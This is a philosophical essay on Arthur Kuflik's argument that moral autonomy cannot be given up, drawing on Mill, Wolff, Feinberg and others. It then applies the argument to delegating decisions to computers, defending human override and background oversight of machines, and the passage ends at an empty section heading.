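# Arthur Kuflik on Why Moral Autonomy Cannot Be Given Up, and What This Means for Delegating to Machines

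## What would it mean to give up one's autonomy?

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik wrote two papers on whether people who hand their decisions to someone else are still responsible for what follows. In "The Inalienability of Autonomy" (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 1984), he argued that nobody can surrender moral autonomy, even by consent. In *Computers in control* (1999), he asked how much responsibility people may pass to computers. Columbia University's staff page, *Arthur Kuflik, PhD*, lists him as a lecturer in bioethics with a doctorate from Princeton, and as a core member of the university's master's programme in bioethics since 2010.

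The question is hard because both "autonomy" and "cannot be given up" have several meanings. The claim that autonomy cannot be given up is obviously true under some combinations of these meanings and obviously false under others. The interesting combinations are those where the answer is not obvious.

### Capacity, right and responsibility

Darwall (2006) recounts in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that "autonomy" first meant a right that states assumed to run their own affairs. English speakers began to use the word of individuals only in the nineteenth century, and in more than one sense. One sense came from Immanuel Kant, who saw autonomy as a property of the will, which is autonomous when it gives itself the law it follows.

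Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, counted four modern meanings of "autonomy". *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman's 1988 survey of the field, lists them: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character drawn from that condition, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. Christman takes the actual condition to be the core meaning, on which the other three depend.

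To ask whether autonomy can be given up, we need to distinguish the capacity to judge for oneself, the right to decide, and the responsibility to do the judging and answer for the result. One of these can be lost or overridden while another remains. Christman describes parents who keep secretly buying their adolescent child's clothes, and even a car, as a surprise before the child has had a chance to choose. They override the child's right to decide, though the child can still judge perfectly well. Similarly, a man who drinks a bottle of whisky has badly damaged his capacity to judge, but he is still responsible for the crash on the way home. A soldier who has no right to choose the target is still responsible for shooting prisoners.

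Moral autonomy means governing one's conduct by one's own judgment of what is right and taking responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from personal autonomy, a trait that people can show in any part of their lives, whether or not a moral obligation is involved. Choosing a career calls for personal autonomy, while deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud calls for moral autonomy as well. Someone could choose a career independently but simply defer to others about whether to report the fraud.

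### Impossible, void or wrong

To alienate something is to give it up or transfer it in a way that one cannot reverse at will. Selling a house alienates it, unlike lending it to a friend for the summer. Something is inalienable if its holder cannot alienate it, even willingly. But "cannot" might mean that the transfer is impossible, that the attempt has no binding force, or that the attempt is wrong.

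The argument that autonomy cannot be given up rests on what it is to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), only the agent can initiate her own actions, so in forming an intention she has to treat her own judgment as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's command or advice. Because she cannot avoid this, the entry describes our authority over ourselves as inalienable. It also concedes that this authority may amount to little, since a person can hold it much as a figurehead holds office, with no real power over what moves her.

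An attempt to give up one's autonomy may instead lack binding force. The person signs the paper or makes the vow, and may go on to obey for years, but the other party gains no right to obedience and the person is still entitled to leave. Lawyers would call the agreement void.

On the other hand, if giving up autonomy is wrong, it should also be possible, because there is little point in a duty to refrain from something nobody can do. A philosopher who wants to blame people for surrendering their judgment therefore has to explain in what sense they actually surrender it.

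A patient with high blood pressure takes a tablet because her doctor told her to, though she does not understand the pharmacology. She has put the doctor's judgment in place of her own on the choice of drug, so it is clearly possible to hand over judgment on some matter, and there is clearly nothing wrong with her doing so. It also does not bind her. If she stops taking the tablet next week, she may be foolish, but she will not have broken a contract with the doctor, and even if she had promised to take it, the doctor would not be entitled to force her.

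Suppose the tablets make her faint, and she has already fainted twice at the wheel, but she keeps taking them and driving her children to school because the doctor never mentioned driving. She is still able to notice the problem and has the right to do something about it, but she has stopped exercising the judgment she owes her children, and she will share the blame if she crashes. A defender of the impossibility reading can point out that she decided for herself each morning to take the tablet. But so did the sensible patient, so if "autonomy cannot be given up" means only this, the claim does not distinguish reasonable trust from recklessness.

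### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

The classic argument that consent has limits comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and it concerns which agreements are binding. The law of England, like that of most other countries Mill thought civilised, treated a contract to sell oneself as a slave as null and void, and Mill agreed. He did so even though two of his other views seem to support enforcing any agreement that competent adults make about their own lives. He held that society may not interfere with conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it, and that people should generally keep their agreements.

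1. The reason for leaving a person's voluntary acts alone is consideration for that person's liberty.
2. A voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the thing chosen desirable, or at least endurable, and people's good is on the whole best served by letting them pursue it in their own way.
3. Someone who sells himself into slavery abdicates his liberty. He gives up every future use of it beyond that single act.
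4. The sale therefore defeats the very purpose that justified letting him dispose of himself.
5. From then on he is in a position that no longer has the presumption in its favour that staying in it voluntarily would supply.
6. So the principle of freedom cannot demand that others honour the sale. In Mill's words, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom."

There are two arguments here. One is that a permission that exists for the sake of liberty does not extend to destroying it. The other, in the second and fifth steps, is about evidence. A servant who is free to leave but stays shows every day that the arrangement suits him, whereas a slave's presence is evidence only that he once signed. The evidence argument seems stronger, because it does not depend on a paradox about being free to be unfree. It requires only that people change their minds and that a single old choice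 is poor evidence about a whole life.

Mill wrote that his reasons were "evidently of far wider application" than slavery. He accepted that the necessities of life continually require us to consent to some restrictions of our freedom, but not to resign it. He thought that perhaps all contracts, except those about money or money's worth, should leave some liberty to back out. He discussed Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that engagements involving personal services should never bind in law beyond a limited time, and that either party should be able to end a marriage by declaring the will to do so. Mill thought the matter was more complicated, because a person who has encouraged someone to build plans on a promise owes them something, and a marriage may have produced children. In his view, these obligations should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave but make a great difference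 to the moral freedom, so a person may be entitled to withdraw from an arrangement and still do wrong in withdrawing.

Later writers have extended the purpose argument well beyond slavery. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, discusses two of them. Gerald Dworkin drew from Mill's passage the principle that paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good and against their wishes, is justified only where it preserves a wider range of freedom for them. He thought this covered seatbelt laws and fluoride in the water supply as well as slavery. Richard Doerflinger used the slavery case against assisted suicide, on the ground that a dead person has even less freedom than a slave. Sneddon argues that both, like Mill, picked the wrong value, because freedom matters as a means to autonomy. Autonomy has a shallow form, which is making an autonomous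 choice, and a deep form, which is being a person who rules herself. Selling oneself may be an autonomous choice, but it is objectionable because it sacrifices the deep form to the shallow one.

Not everyone thinks Mill needs this repair. In *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, Fuchs (2001) reads the passage as consistent with Mill's utilitarianism, the view that actions and rules are right insofar as they promote happiness. He also finds at least three senses of autonomy in Mill's text. Feinberg criticised Mill's treatment of the slavery contract from the perspective of the person who wants to sign it.

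Mill's conclusion is narrower than the thesis that moral autonomy is inalienable. He argued that others should not enforce a person's sale of himself into slavery, but not that a person is unable to live in total obedience, or even that doing so would be wrong while he remains free to leave. Mill was also writing about liberty of action, which a person can lack while still judging clearly what is right, or have without ever bothering to judge.

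### Wolff on obeying because one is told to

Robert Paul Wolff (1970) started from the duty to judge. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, part of his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, he asked whether any state has a right to rule and concluded that none could.

Wolff defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. A gunman who takes a wallet has power over the victim but no authority. A person who gives a convincing argument does not exercise authority either, since the listener who acts on it is following the argument. Strictly speaking, to obey is to do what someone says because that person says it. Much of what follows depends on this definition.

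Wolff held that because people can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, they have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for what they do. This includes gaining knowledge, examining one's motives, predicting outcomes and criticising one's principles. Responsible people can be mistaken about what is right, but they do try to find out, and each insists on being the sole judge of the moral constraints on his or her own conduct. They may learn about their obligations from others only as one mathematician learns from another, by hearing a proof and seeing for themselves that it is valid, and not as one learns from an explorer, by believing reports of places they have never seen.

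It follows that an autonomous person may do what another says, but never because the other has said it. In Wolff's example, the captain of a sinking ship gives orders for the lifeboats, everyone else is obeying, and a passenger decides to go along because confusion would lead to deaths. That passenger has not acknowledged the captain's authority, Wolff argued, since the same reasons would have applied if another passenger had started shouting orders and people had happened to listen. The state, though, claims that citizens have a duty to obey the law because it is the law. Anyone who meets the obligation to be autonomous must deny that duty, so anarchism is the only political doctrine compatible with autonomy. Wolff's anarchist need not break any laws, and may follow those of the home country out of prudence and concern for public order, as a tourist does in Great Britain.

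Wolff held that people can give up their autonomy but not their responsibility. Responsibility follows from the capacity to choose, so a person who has submitted entirely to someone else's will remains responsible for what he or she does. People forfeit their autonomy at will whenever they accept another's commands as final without trying to work out whether those commands are good or wise. Wolff thought Rousseau was right that nobody can become a slave by choice, if this means that even slaves are morally responsible for their acts, but wrong if it means that people cannot put themselves into mindless obedience. In Wolff's view they do this all the time, although they have a duty to remain autonomous.

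Wolff wrote that people can forfeit their autonomy in degrees. A person may give up independent judgment on one question or one type of question, for a year or for life, on everything or on everything except killing. The difficulty begins with his example of a patient who commits to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and so forfeits autonomy about health and nothing else. Wolff granted that this is obviously reasonable at least some of the time. He even wondered whether, in a world full of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable *not* to give up one's autonomy.

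This is hard to reconcile with calling autonomy the primary obligation. Wolff did not treat the doctor like the ship's captain, though he might have said that the patient judges it wise to follow medical advice, acts on that judgment, and forfeits nothing. The patient does seem to rely on the doctor's word as one relies on an explorer's report, rather than checking the reasoning as one checks a proof. Wolff's case against the state also depends on the condition that everyone has a continuing obligation to achieve the highest degree of autonomy possible. Read strictly, that means the woman who takes her blood pressure tablets on trust violates her obligation. Critics have raised a similar worry about promising, since a person who promises to obey someone, even within narrow limits, also appears to have given up some autonomy.

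Relaxing the obligation creates the opposite difficulty. If the patient may defer because the doctor knows better, then it seems anyone may defer on any subject where somebody else knows better, including morality, since some people do seem to have better moral judgment than others. A man might resolve to do whatever such a person says, for life, in his dealings with everyone. On Wolff's account this differs from taking the tablets only in degree, and Wolff gave no rule for where reasonable forfeiture stops. Mill's argument would prevent anyone from holding the man to his resolution. But it gives no ground for objecting if he remains free to leave and simply never asks whether what he is told to do to other people is right.

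## Can a person consent to give up moral autonomy for good?

Suppose the man who resolved to obey a wiser friend for life now signs a contract that takes away his freedom to leave. Kuflik's thesis implies that the contract does not oblige him to obey every order the friend gives him about what to do to other people.

Kuflik seems to mean that people who consent to give up their moral autonomy still have the responsibility to judge, and that nobody gains a right to their unquestioning obedience. He does not seem to think surrender is impossible, since he warns of an "irresponsible abdication of autonomy" in the subtitle of his 1999 paper on computers.

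### A reconstruction of the argument

Feinberg (1986) made a closely related argument about slavery in *Harm to Self*, and in a note he cited Kuflik's 1984 paper as another discussion of the same point. Feinberg's premises about duties to others are therefore a reasonable starting point for the reconstruction below. Steps 1, 2 and 5 come from Feinberg, and the rest is conjecture about what else Kuflik's thesis needs.

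1. Everyone has duties to other people, such as the duty not to kill them.
2. Each of these duties corresponds to a right that the other person holds, so the person who has the duty cannot cancel it.
3. To keep these duties, a person has to judge whether what he is about to do would violate one of them, or at least whether he has good reason to trust someone else's judgment about it.
4. The responsibility to make that judgment therefore comes with the duties, and he cannot cancel it either.
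5. Two people cannot dispose of a third person's rights by an agreement between themselves.
6. An agreement to do whatever someone commands, permanently and without ever reconsidering, would cancel the responsibility to judge if it were binding.
7. So the agreement does not bind. The person who signed it still has to judge what he does to others, and he does wrong if he stops.

Mill's argument was about the seller's own liberty, whereas this one is about everybody the seller might be told to harm. It therefore holds whether or not independence is good for the person who gives it up. Consent makes no difference because people can waive only their own claims, and the claims at stake here belong to others.

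Step 3, which says that a duty not to hurt people brings with it a duty to judge for oneself, is the one to worry about. A man with a terrible temper might learn that whenever he and his sister disagree about how to treat their elderly father, she turns out to be right. He will then treat his father better if he does as she says. He can do so and still meet the duty in step 3, because he has judged, on good evidence, that her judgment is better than his, and he would presumably notice if she started stealing from their father. If step 3 required him to work out every question independently, it would be false, because he would treat his father worse by following it.

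### Deference, abdication and promises to obey

The brother defers to his sister by acting on her judgment in place of his own. He would abdicate if he also gave up the responsibility to judge whether to keep deferring, for example by resolving to do as she says even if the money starts to disappear. The difference does not depend on how much he hands over. A nurse may follow a hundred dosage instructions a day without abdicating, while a clerk who shreds one box of documents because "it's not my place to ask" may have abdicated completely. In 1999, Kuflik likewise allowed people to defer to computers as long as they keep the responsibility to review them.

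The same line helps with promises of obedience, which are a problem for any theory that prizes autonomy. Say a novice monk promises to obey his abbot. The promise gives him a duty to get up at four and to work in the laundry when he would rather be in the library, and this duty may hold even when he thinks the laundry is badly organised. But if the abbot tells him to burn letters showing that another monk has been abusing a child, the promise gives him no reason at all to burn them.

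If the promise never covered such orders, there is no conflict, but even a limited promise of obedience leaves the novice to check orders against its limits, because the abbot won't. He has given up the choice of where to work but kept his moral autonomy. An unlimited promise would be void wherever it went beyond those limits.

### Feinberg's murderous master

Feinberg's view is a good test of the argument because he was so willing to let people decide what to do with their own lives. He believed in personal sovereignty, the right of competent adults to decide matters within their own domain, even unwisely. When that right conflicts with a person's own good, he held that the right takes precedence, provided that the choice is voluntary and mainly affects the person making it.

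Feinberg then asked whether a sovereign person can give up sovereignty itself, as a state can. If the Canadian Parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, but Soviet threats of military intervention prevented it, Canada could reasonably complain that the threats had violated its autonomy, even though they had preserved its independence. Feinberg saw nothing paradoxical in this, and he thought that anyone who applies the idea of sovereignty to persons has to accept that a person may also choose to stop being independent.

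Feinberg's most persuasive example is a benevolent man who sells himself into slavery for ten million dollars, paid in advance to a sick widow's children or to medical research. Feinberg asked whether this was any stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles. He also took from the philosopher Richard Arneson the objection that Mill's reason for refusing such contracts would justify too much. If the aim is to preserve people's future freedom, the state should also ban cigarettes and fried food, because they kill people and the dead have no freedom. Feinberg preferred reasons that do not override the seller's choice, such as the fact that enforcement would require organised manhunts, bringing runaways back in irons, and prosecuting anyone who helped them.

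Feinberg thought a person could give up the right to run his own life, but not his duties to others or his "ultimate accountability" for what he does. Suppose that A, the master, orders B, his voluntary slave, to murder C. B's duty not to kill C corresponds to C's right not to be killed, so B could not give up the duty without giving up C's right, which is not his to give up. Feinberg also rejected the excuse that B was only an instrument in A's hands. He wrote, "No man can make himself into a mere instrument of another's will," and he rejected superior orders as an excuse for atrocities for the same reason.

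This shows that B still had the duty and that he is to blame afterwards. It does not quite show that he had a responsibility to judge beforehand, which Kuflik's thesis requires. The difference hardly matters in a murder, because B can't fail to notice what he is doing. But suppose that A tells B to leave a sealed parcel on C's doorstep, B asks no questions, and the parcel turns out to be a bomb. Whether we blame B depends on whether he should have wondered about the parcel, given what he knew about A. If B had really sold the responsibility to judge along with everything else, he could answer that he no longer had to wonder. Slaves would then be accountable only for crimes they could not help recognising, and a careful master could get almost anything done. Steps 3 and 4 therefore add a great deal to Feinberg's conclusion.

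These arguments give the would-be slave little protection. In the note that mentions Kuflik, Feinberg credits Robert Schopp with the point that liberal principles cannot justify slavery in the strict sense, in which slaves become like cattle in every moral and legal respect. People cannot contract away their personhood, so they cannot make themselves immune from the criminal laws that protect others. But neither this objection nor the reconstructed argument rules out a contract to obey in everything *except* where obedience would wrong someone else. Under such a contract, a man could keep his moral autonomy and sell every other freedom, and anyone who wants to stop him needs Mill's reasons or Feinberg's practical ones.

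### Odysseus and the car keys

Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and he orders them not to release him, whatever he says, until they are out of danger. When he hears the song, he demands to be untied, but they refuse. Feinberg thought the crew were right, because the Sirens had enchanted Odysseus and the demand was not really his. He treated everyday cases the same way, such as a friend who promises to wake someone at five in the morning and ignore the protests, or a host who promises not to pour a third drink for a guest with a drinking problem.

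In these cases people give up control that they cannot take back at will, at least for a while. So moral autonomy does not require being able to reverse every decision at every moment. A woman who gives her host her car keys before she starts drinking, and tells him to keep them until morning, is protecting other people on the road. She is using her moral judgment when it works best. She has also given up only one decision, for one night, for a reason she understands, and in the morning she can think about whether to do it again. Odysseus likewise did not agree to obey the crew for the rest of his life.

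Feinberg leaned towards letting a person's earlier decision stand over a later one when both are equally voluntary, as when someone calm and well-informed changes his mind. He argued that the earlier and later selves are one person at different times, and that promising would make no sense otherwise. He acknowledged an opposing view that the later self is sometimes enough of a separate person to have its own claim to decide.

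Moral autonomy does not depend on settling this question about personal identity. Suppose that Odysseus, tied up but lucid, sees one of his sailors fall overboard and signals to the others to turn back. They should do so whichever Odysseus is the real one, because the earlier Odysseus had no right to decide that the sailor should drown.

### Waiving rights and transferring agency

Kershnar (2003) defends slavery contracts more directly in *A liberal argument for slavery*, which lists Kuflik's 1984 paper among its references. He argues that people can waive their right against enslavement, as well as their right to withhold a benefit from others, and that someone who voluntarily waives both violates nobody's rights. Since liberals presume in favour of liberty of contract, he concludes that they ought to permit the arrangement. One of his cases is a criminal who agrees to enslavement if the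 state or the victim's agent gives up its claim to punish him harshly. Kershnar denies that such consent is necessarily involuntary or irrational, and that the contract is logically impossible for the criminal to fulfil. He grants that allowing these contracts may have undesirable consequences, but he thinks a liberal needs more than this to forbid them.

Consequences probably count for more than Kershnar allows, since the manhunts and prosecutions that worried Feinberg would harm people who never agreed to anything. But even if Kershnar is right, he has shown only that people can waive their own rights. A criminal who becomes a drug dealer's slave may have waived his claim to wages and days off, but he has not waived any rights of the teenagers the dealer tells him to sell drugs to.

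The economist and philosopher David Ellerman takes the opposite side. In *Inalienable Rights*, he complains that modern liberals have forgotten how often past defenders of slavery appealed to consent. Roman law allowed a free person over twenty to be sold into slavery in return for a share of the price. In the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws that let free Black people become slaves "voluntarily". More recently, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that a free system would allow people to sell themselves.

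Ellerman thinks the important distinction is between alienating a power and delegating it. Medieval lawyers disagreed over whether the Roman people had irrevocably transferred their power to the emperor or had only granted him its use. If they had transferred it, the emperor ruled in his own name, but if they had only granted its use, they could take it back. This is close to the difference between abdication and deference, applied to a whole people.

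Ellerman objects that a slavery contract cannot in fact transfer responsible agency. Someone who sells a horse has no further part in where it goes, but someone who sells himself must still carry out every order, so he is still acting and still answerable, whatever his legal status. Ellerman (2024) concludes that any institution which in effect treats a person as a non-person is illegitimate even if the person consents. He applies this to human trafficking and to the old form of marriage in which a wife gave up her separate legal personality. The *Source-Paper on Inalienability Theory* (2018) traces the idea of inalienability to the Stoics and quotes Seneca: "It is a mistake to think that slavery penetrates the entire man."

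This explains well why B shares the guilt for murdering C. It is less clear that it voids the contract. A buyer could say that he never wanted the slave's agency, only a lifetime of obedience, which the slave can supply. Seneca's remark might reassure him, since it suggests that the slave keeps the better part of himself. Ellerman also accepts that his argument rules out the ordinary employment contract, which he regards as renting a person. Many readers will take that as a sign that the argument is flawed. An accountant who can resign, and who refuses to falsify the books, seems to have kept the autonomy that matters. The argument from duties to others gives a more believable result, because it allows the accountant's job and voids only the part of a contract that would require her to falsify the books if told to.

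### Does obeying someone remove responsibility?

All of this assumes that people who obey are still responsible for what they do. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, defends that assumption against anarchists such as Wolff and against pessimists about moral testimony, who see something wrong with believing a moral claim just because someone else says it is true. According to the paper, both groups fear that people who defer to others evade responsibility for their own beliefs and actions.

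The paper draws its answer from the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who wrote that however obedient one is, "one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". She compared conscience to memory. Everyone has to rely on their own memory to some extent, but only a fool treats it as the final authority. In the paper's illustration, a lecturer who can't remember whether she attended December's faculty meeting looks it up in the minutes. She still relies partly on her own memory, because she had to remember that someone took good notes. Similarly, a person who acts on moral advice has chosen whom to ask and has to apply the advice to the case at hand.

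*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* leaves open which of two meanings "can hardly escape" has. On one reading, it is impossible to obey without being responsible, because a person who obeys an order has to know what she is doing and make it part of her own aims, and nobody else can do that for her. A financial adviser can explain to a client that a launderette in a certain street would make money, but he cannot make being rich her aim.

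Alternatively, unthinking obedience may be possible but defective. The paper describes Flora, who is severely depressed and predicts from past behavior alone that she will buy flowers on the way home from therapy. She watches herself do it as if watching someone else. A person might conceivably obey orders in this state and escape responsibility, but no authority could have a right to such obedience. If this is correct, a command to obey without thinking is not binding, as Kuflik's thesis requires.

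The paper also uses two students to show how people can defer well or badly. Evan reads the arguments for vegetarianism, finds the objections equally convincing, and asks his professor what she thinks because he believes she knows better. Devan hasn't done the reading and goes along with the professor out of laziness. According to the paper, both are responsible for the beliefs they form, but Evan has done nothing wrong.

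This does not fully answer Wolff, who already agreed that people who obey are responsible for what they do. His complaint was that they have not tried to find out what they ought to do. Devan is a good example, because she is to blame for not trying. So the paper gives good grounds for thinking that nobody escapes responsibility by deferring, but people can still neglect that responsibility.

Feinberg's and Kershnar's objections concern the right to run one's own life, and both could succeed without releasing anyone from the responsibility to judge. A person who distrusts his own judgment raises a more awkward problem. Suppose a man with recurring delusions knows he will eventually start to suspect his doctor, and asks his brother to decide when he should stop trusting her. He is now deferring even about when to defer, which seems sensible, but he still needs some reason to trust his brother.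 If his delusions become so bad that he cannot judge whether to trust his brother, he is no longer responsible for judging it, but that is because he is ill, not because he agreed to give up the responsibility.

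## What may people hand over to computers, according to Kuflik?

Kuflik thinks people may give a computer almost any job that it does well, but they remain responsible for checking on it. His 1999 paper replaces the wiser friend or the abbot with a machine. Kuflik was partly replying to a 1979 paper by the philosopher James Moor, and Weckert (2007) reprinted the two papers side by side in the anthology *Computer Ethics*.

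Kuflik considered computers that run other machines, such as autopilots, and "expert systems", programs that do things like diagnose diseases or prospect for minerals. He noted that an expert system may start as an adviser and end up in charge by default because there is nobody else to ask.

### Six senses of "responsible"

People often say that computers are becoming "responsible" for more and more decisions. Kuflik thought this sounds natural only because "responsible" has at least six meanings.

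| Sense | Meaning | Can a computer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being the immediate cause, as a hurricane is responsible for felling an oak | Yes |
| Functional role | Doing a job within a system, as the heart is responsible for pumping blood | Yes |
| Moral accountability | Being someone whom others can properly ask for reasons, an apology or amends | Not in 1999 |
| Honorific | Taking care over one's effects on others; the opposite of "irresponsible" | Only if it is morally accountable |
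| Role | Justifiably holding a particular task | It can do the task but not answer for it |
| Oversight | Reviewing another's work, and backing it up, overriding it or suspending it | It can monitor but not answer for the monitoring |

Kuflik did not explicitly address every row. The last two answers follow from his remarks that role responsibility seems to combine functional role with moral accountability, and that oversight is a special form of role responsibility.

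A computer might be able to produce an explanation, but moral accountability takes more than that. An accountable person can consider reasons she had not thought of, admit that her own were not good enough, and try to make amends.

Kuflik held that the people who design and program computers bear the ultimate moral responsibility for the results, because a computer only carries out their decisions about which factors to consider and how to consider them. Moor pointed out to him that a program can evolve beyond what its programmers wrote. Kuflik replied that if humans programmed it to evolve, then "in some sense" they must still be responsible. This reply is vague. We might blame a programmer for releasing software that rewrites itself, but it is less obvious that we should blame her for each thing it does afterward.

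Separating these meanings lets Kuflik ask how much of a job accountable people may responsibly give to a computer without keeping oversight.

### Fallible designers

One complaint against computer control is that people make mistakes, so the machines they build to correct their mistakes will contain mistakes too. Kuflik supported this with a long series of quotations from software engineers, mostly from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Martyn Thomas, whose company wrote high-reliability software for Britain's air force, described a module of only 100 lines with 38 million paths through it. Valid input could follow 500,000 of them, and no one could test them all. Small errors can also have huge effects. A single wrong character in a control program sent the rocket carrying the Mariner 1 spacecraft off course. Some engineers tried having several teams write the same program and using the output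 that most versions agreed on, but the teams often made the same mistakes.

A program can also work exactly as its designers specified and still fail. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when specifying how the system should act.

Kuflik's main example of misplaced trust was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. It gave a fatal overdose to a 66-year-old patient in Texas after an operator tried to correct a mistaken command. The patient cried out in agony, and a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thought the staff should have been ready to shut the machine down, though not that they should have delivered the radiation by hand. Staying ready may be harder than it sounds. One operator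 testified that she had got used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, according to the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

Kuflik concluded that, for now, people should mostly avoid giving computers control of tasks where lives are at stake. Where continuous human control would be even less reliable than computer control, he thought people might still need to be able to step in.

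He also warned that people who rely on a program too much can lose touch with the experience that went into it, which magnifies human error. His example came from the engineer Henry Petroski. When engineers calculated stresses by hand, the work took so long that they generally made structures stronger than necessary. With a computer, they could find the lightest structure that would hold. But if an engineer describes the structure to the computer incorrectly, there is little spare strength to absorb the mistake, and an engineer with no feel for the structure is unlikely to notice that the numbers look wrong.

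### Gifts and crosswords

The other complaint applies even to a machine that never fails. Kuflik imagined a system called Gift-Perfect, which stores information about the people its owner loves. The owner types "birthday gift for Mom", and the system works out what would make her happy, orders it and pays for it. She gets a present she likes, but Kuflik thought this would miss much of the point of giving one, which is partly to show that her child has thought about her. Effort alone is not enough, because someone can go to great lengths to buy a present that he would like himself. Similarly, a computer that solves a crossword faster than its owner saves him no trouble, because the whole point of a crossword is to do it.

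Kuflik took these cases as evidence against judging a life only by its results, and concluded that how an outcome comes about and who brings it about can matter too. Someone who judges by results could reply that having thought about one's mother is itself a good result. Even so, the examples show that a machine's better performance is not always enough to decide whether to use it. Kuflik also thought it could be right to give tedious work to a computer that is *less* reliable than a person, if its mistakes would not seriously affect anyone's life or health.

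This complaint does little to support oversight. Someone who uses Gift-Perfect and carefully checks every order is still not choosing the present.

### Override and background oversight

Kuflik argued that pilots should be able to override an autopilot even if it is safer than any human pilot, because a computer can be more reliable overall without being more reliable in every situation that people can recognise. A pilot should not take over because he is bored, or because he thinks he could save 5 percent on fuel. But if the plane is heading into the side of a mountain, it would be foolish to do nothing because the computer is usually right. To check that he is not hallucinating, the pilot can ask the co-pilot and the flight attendants whether they see the mountain too. Designers could also require two crew members to enter codes before the override works.

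Kuflik distinguished three powers that people might keep:

- **Unlimited override:** stepping in whenever they think they know better.
- **Special-contingency override:** stepping in only in well-defined emergencies.
- **Background oversight:** reviewing the computer's performance from time to time, and changing or ending its role if necessary.

Kuflik thought that special-contingency override was often a good idea but that people might sometimes reasonably give it up. Whether they should depends on how often they would use it badly. Suppose an autopilot left to itself would crash on one flight in a million, and pilots with an override would prevent nine out of ten of these crashes. If the pilots also caused one crash in every two million flights by stepping in wrongly, the override would reduce the total from 1 to 0.6 crashes per million flights. If they caused two per million, the total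 would rise to 2.1, and it would be better to remove the override.

But Kuflik thought responsible people could never reasonably give up background oversight. The airline that removes the override can still review the crash records every year and ground the planes.

His reason comes from his account of moral autonomy, which he described as a kind of "higher-order control" over the moral quality of one's life. A person can have this control without constantly deliberating or being self-sufficient. Kuflik allowed a "division of moral labor", in which one person relies on another who is better placed to judge. The person who relies on another must be prepared to justify doing so. She keeps her autonomy by staying alert to signs that something has gone badly wrong, and by occasionally reviewing her life and its principles.

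Patients already treat doctors this way. A patient may trust a well-recommended doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, but she should stop trusting him if he is drunk, rambles about the distant past or prescribes sex with himself. Kuflik thought the belief that the greatest expert deserves unconditional obedience was one of the oldest mistakes in philosophy, going back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

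Kuflik described the review as checking whether the expert or machine is doing what people authorised it to do. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because the radar that reported the moon was doing what its designers had specified. But he also wrote that people must watch for developments that defeat the purpose of relying on the computer, which would include the radar's report of the moon.

Periodic review is also not enough where a single failure would be catastrophic. In a note, Kuflik discussed a retired Russian colonel who denied that his country had a computer that could launch its nuclear missiles by itself and insisted that a human crew underground would have to act. Kuflik shared the colonel's discomfort with a weapons system whose decisions no human could reconsider. An annual review could not undo a launch, so people need to be able to stop such a system when it is about to fire.

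### Moor on decisions computers should never make

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, had apparently rejected the idea that people must always keep control. He thought it was an empirical question which decisions computers could make competently. A computer's record can show its competence when there are clear right answers, as in picking winning horses, but we should also look at its reasons when the standards are fuzzier. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 percent of them acceptable.

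Moor then rejected three rules that he thought sounded plausible. Under these rules, computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, decisions that humans can make better, or decisions that humans cannot override. To challenge the third rule, he imagined that computers drive much more safely than people and that the accident rate soars whenever people take the wheel. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral argument for not letting people take the wheel.

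The only decision Moor would never leave to computers is what our basic goals and values should be. He also held that humans have a "continuing responsibility" to ask how competent a computer is and why using it is better than using a person. He worried that economic pressures would discourage people from asking. A company might announce that a computer had decided to lay off 20 percent of the staff when the computer had only identified the 20 percent with the least seniority.

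Kuflik doubted that he and Moor disagreed, since a continuing responsibility to ask these questions amounts to background oversight. He seems right about the cars, because people can ban drivers from taking the wheel and still check the accident figures. The philosopher John Ladd was stricter. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that he thought humans must always be able to take back control where an error could be disastrous.

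But Moor and Kuflik reached their conclusion in different ways. Moor assumed that the computers he was discussing were not persons and so were not morally responsible for their decisions. He inferred that humans had to remain responsible. If computers became persons, his argument would no longer apply.

### Does oversight depend on computers not being moral agents?

Kuflik wrote that it would be a mistake, "something akin to racism", to assume in advance that only flesh-and-blood beings could be morally accountable. He thought that computers had not reached that point, but that nothing in his argument ruled it out. The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists him among critics who deny that computers can have what moral agency requires, such as emotions, common sense or a mind with intentions, but his paper does not support this.

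Kuflik's case for oversight does not depend on computers lacking moral agency, because he applied the same reasoning to human experts. Doctors are moral agents, but a patient should still notice if her doctor is drunk.

The case seems to depend on computers being fallible. Kuflik argued that fallible people could hardly ever have enough reason to believe they had built an infallible machine. In an epilogue, he imagined machines that love and care, and that always do what is just and kind. He wondered whether people would step aside for them or serve them as believers serve a god, and he doubted that either response fits what morality is about. He suggested that a decent person's role may simply be to live honestly, justly and kindly, and to encourage others to do the same. This argument is much more tentative than the one about the mountain, and it gives little reason to keep the power to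 switch such machines off.

### From human masters to machines

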